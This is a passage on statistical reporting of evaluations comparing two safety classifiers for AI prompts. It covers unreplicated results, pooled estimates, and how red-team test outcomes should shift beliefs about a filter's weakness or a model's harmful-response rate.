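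The team trained classifiers A and B on two stored splits of one pool of 400 prompts, each with 320 prompts for training and 80 for testing. Before training, it defined success as a significant lead in both splits (exact McNemar test, p < 0.05). A's accuracy was 10.0 points higher than B's in the first split (95% interval 1.8 to 18.2, p = 0.04) and 1.3 points higher in the second (−7.6 to 10.1, p = 1.00). A's lead was significant only in the first split, so it did not replicate by the team's criterion. However, chance could explain the 8.8-point difference between the two leads (−2.0 to 19.5). The test sets share 16 prompts, and the other 64 prompts in the second test set were used for training in the first split. Across both splits, A led by 5.6 points (−1 to 12, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the splits). The data are compatible with no advantage for A and with an advantage of more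 than 10 points. The team did not test prompts from other sources.

If the team drew the second split only after seeing the first result, they have to state this in the second sentence. This wouldn't change the numbers, but readers would know that the team might never have drawn a second split if the first result had been less promising.

The abstract should not say that A outperforms B or that the two perform equally well, because the study shows neither. If the comparison was the purpose of the study, the abstract can say that 400 prompts were not enough to tell A and B apart, and give the pooled lead with its interval. If it was one of thirty comparisons, the abstract can leave it out.

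The results table has to include an effect even if it appears in only one split. A team that deletes its unreplicated effects selects on significance twice, once in each split, and the remaining leads will be exaggerated. Anyone who later combines several studies of A and B also needs both the 1.3 and the 10.0.

### When the effect is a sign of harm

In the 400-prompt study, A's lead can also be a warning about B. If B is already screening requests to a deployed model, the first split suggests that B makes avoidable mistakes, some of which may be missed attacks. The evidence is the same under either description, but the consequences of being wrong differ, so the result can justify a follow-up on B even when it would not justify any credit for A.

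A simple calculation shows how far the two decisions can diverge. Suppose that one in ten suspected weaknesses of this kind is real, and that each split has a 50% chance of detecting a real one. A significant result in exactly one of two independent splits is about five times as likely for a real weakness as for an imaginary one, so it raises the probability from 10% to about 37%. At 37%, nobody should announce an improvement. But if p is the probability that the weakness is real, M is the loss that a follow-up would prevent and F is what the follow-up costs, then the follow-up is worthwhile when

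p × M > F.

With p at 0.37, M only has to be about 2.7 times F. Missing a gap in a deployed filter is easily that much worse than spending an afternoon writing fifty new attack prompts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test result should change the odds between two possible rates of harmful responses, one half the other, without considering costs. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response in a test of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, and a test with none multiplies them by 0.77. If a team sees one harmful response in a first test and none in a second independent test of the same size, the odds change by a factor of 1.54 × 0.77, or about 1.2. The harmful response is stronger evidence than its absence, but the two tests together are only weak evidence for the higher rate.

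For more common harms, a clean test is more informative than a test with one harmful response. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is about 1.4 times as informative. Even the test with one harmful response favors the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. One observed harm therefore doesn't always outweigh a clean result.

The reasoning is different if the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. Kaur points out that a reproduced example is then strong evidence that it can, limited only by the chance of a false positive, while a clean test on other prompts provides almost no evidence that it can't if the behavior is rare. If a jailbreak works on B in the first split, B is not safe against it just because the second test set doesn't include it.

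The first follow-up should therefore be to re-examine the prompts that B missed. The team can check their labels, run B on them again and write close variations. If the misses are real, the next step is to estimate how common they are on a fresh sample.

Lowering the standard for warnings produces more false warnings. In 100 comparisons with no real differences, an average of between nine and ten will be significant in exactly one of two independent splits, and about half of those will point towards harm. A team that can run only two follow-ups has to rank its warnings by how serious the harm would be. It should also decide before seeing any results which effects count as signs of harm, because nearly every difference between two classifiers makes one of them look worse.

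Until tests with the new prompts show whether B's weakness replicates, the team should still describe it as unreplicated to whoever decides whether B stays in use in the meantime.
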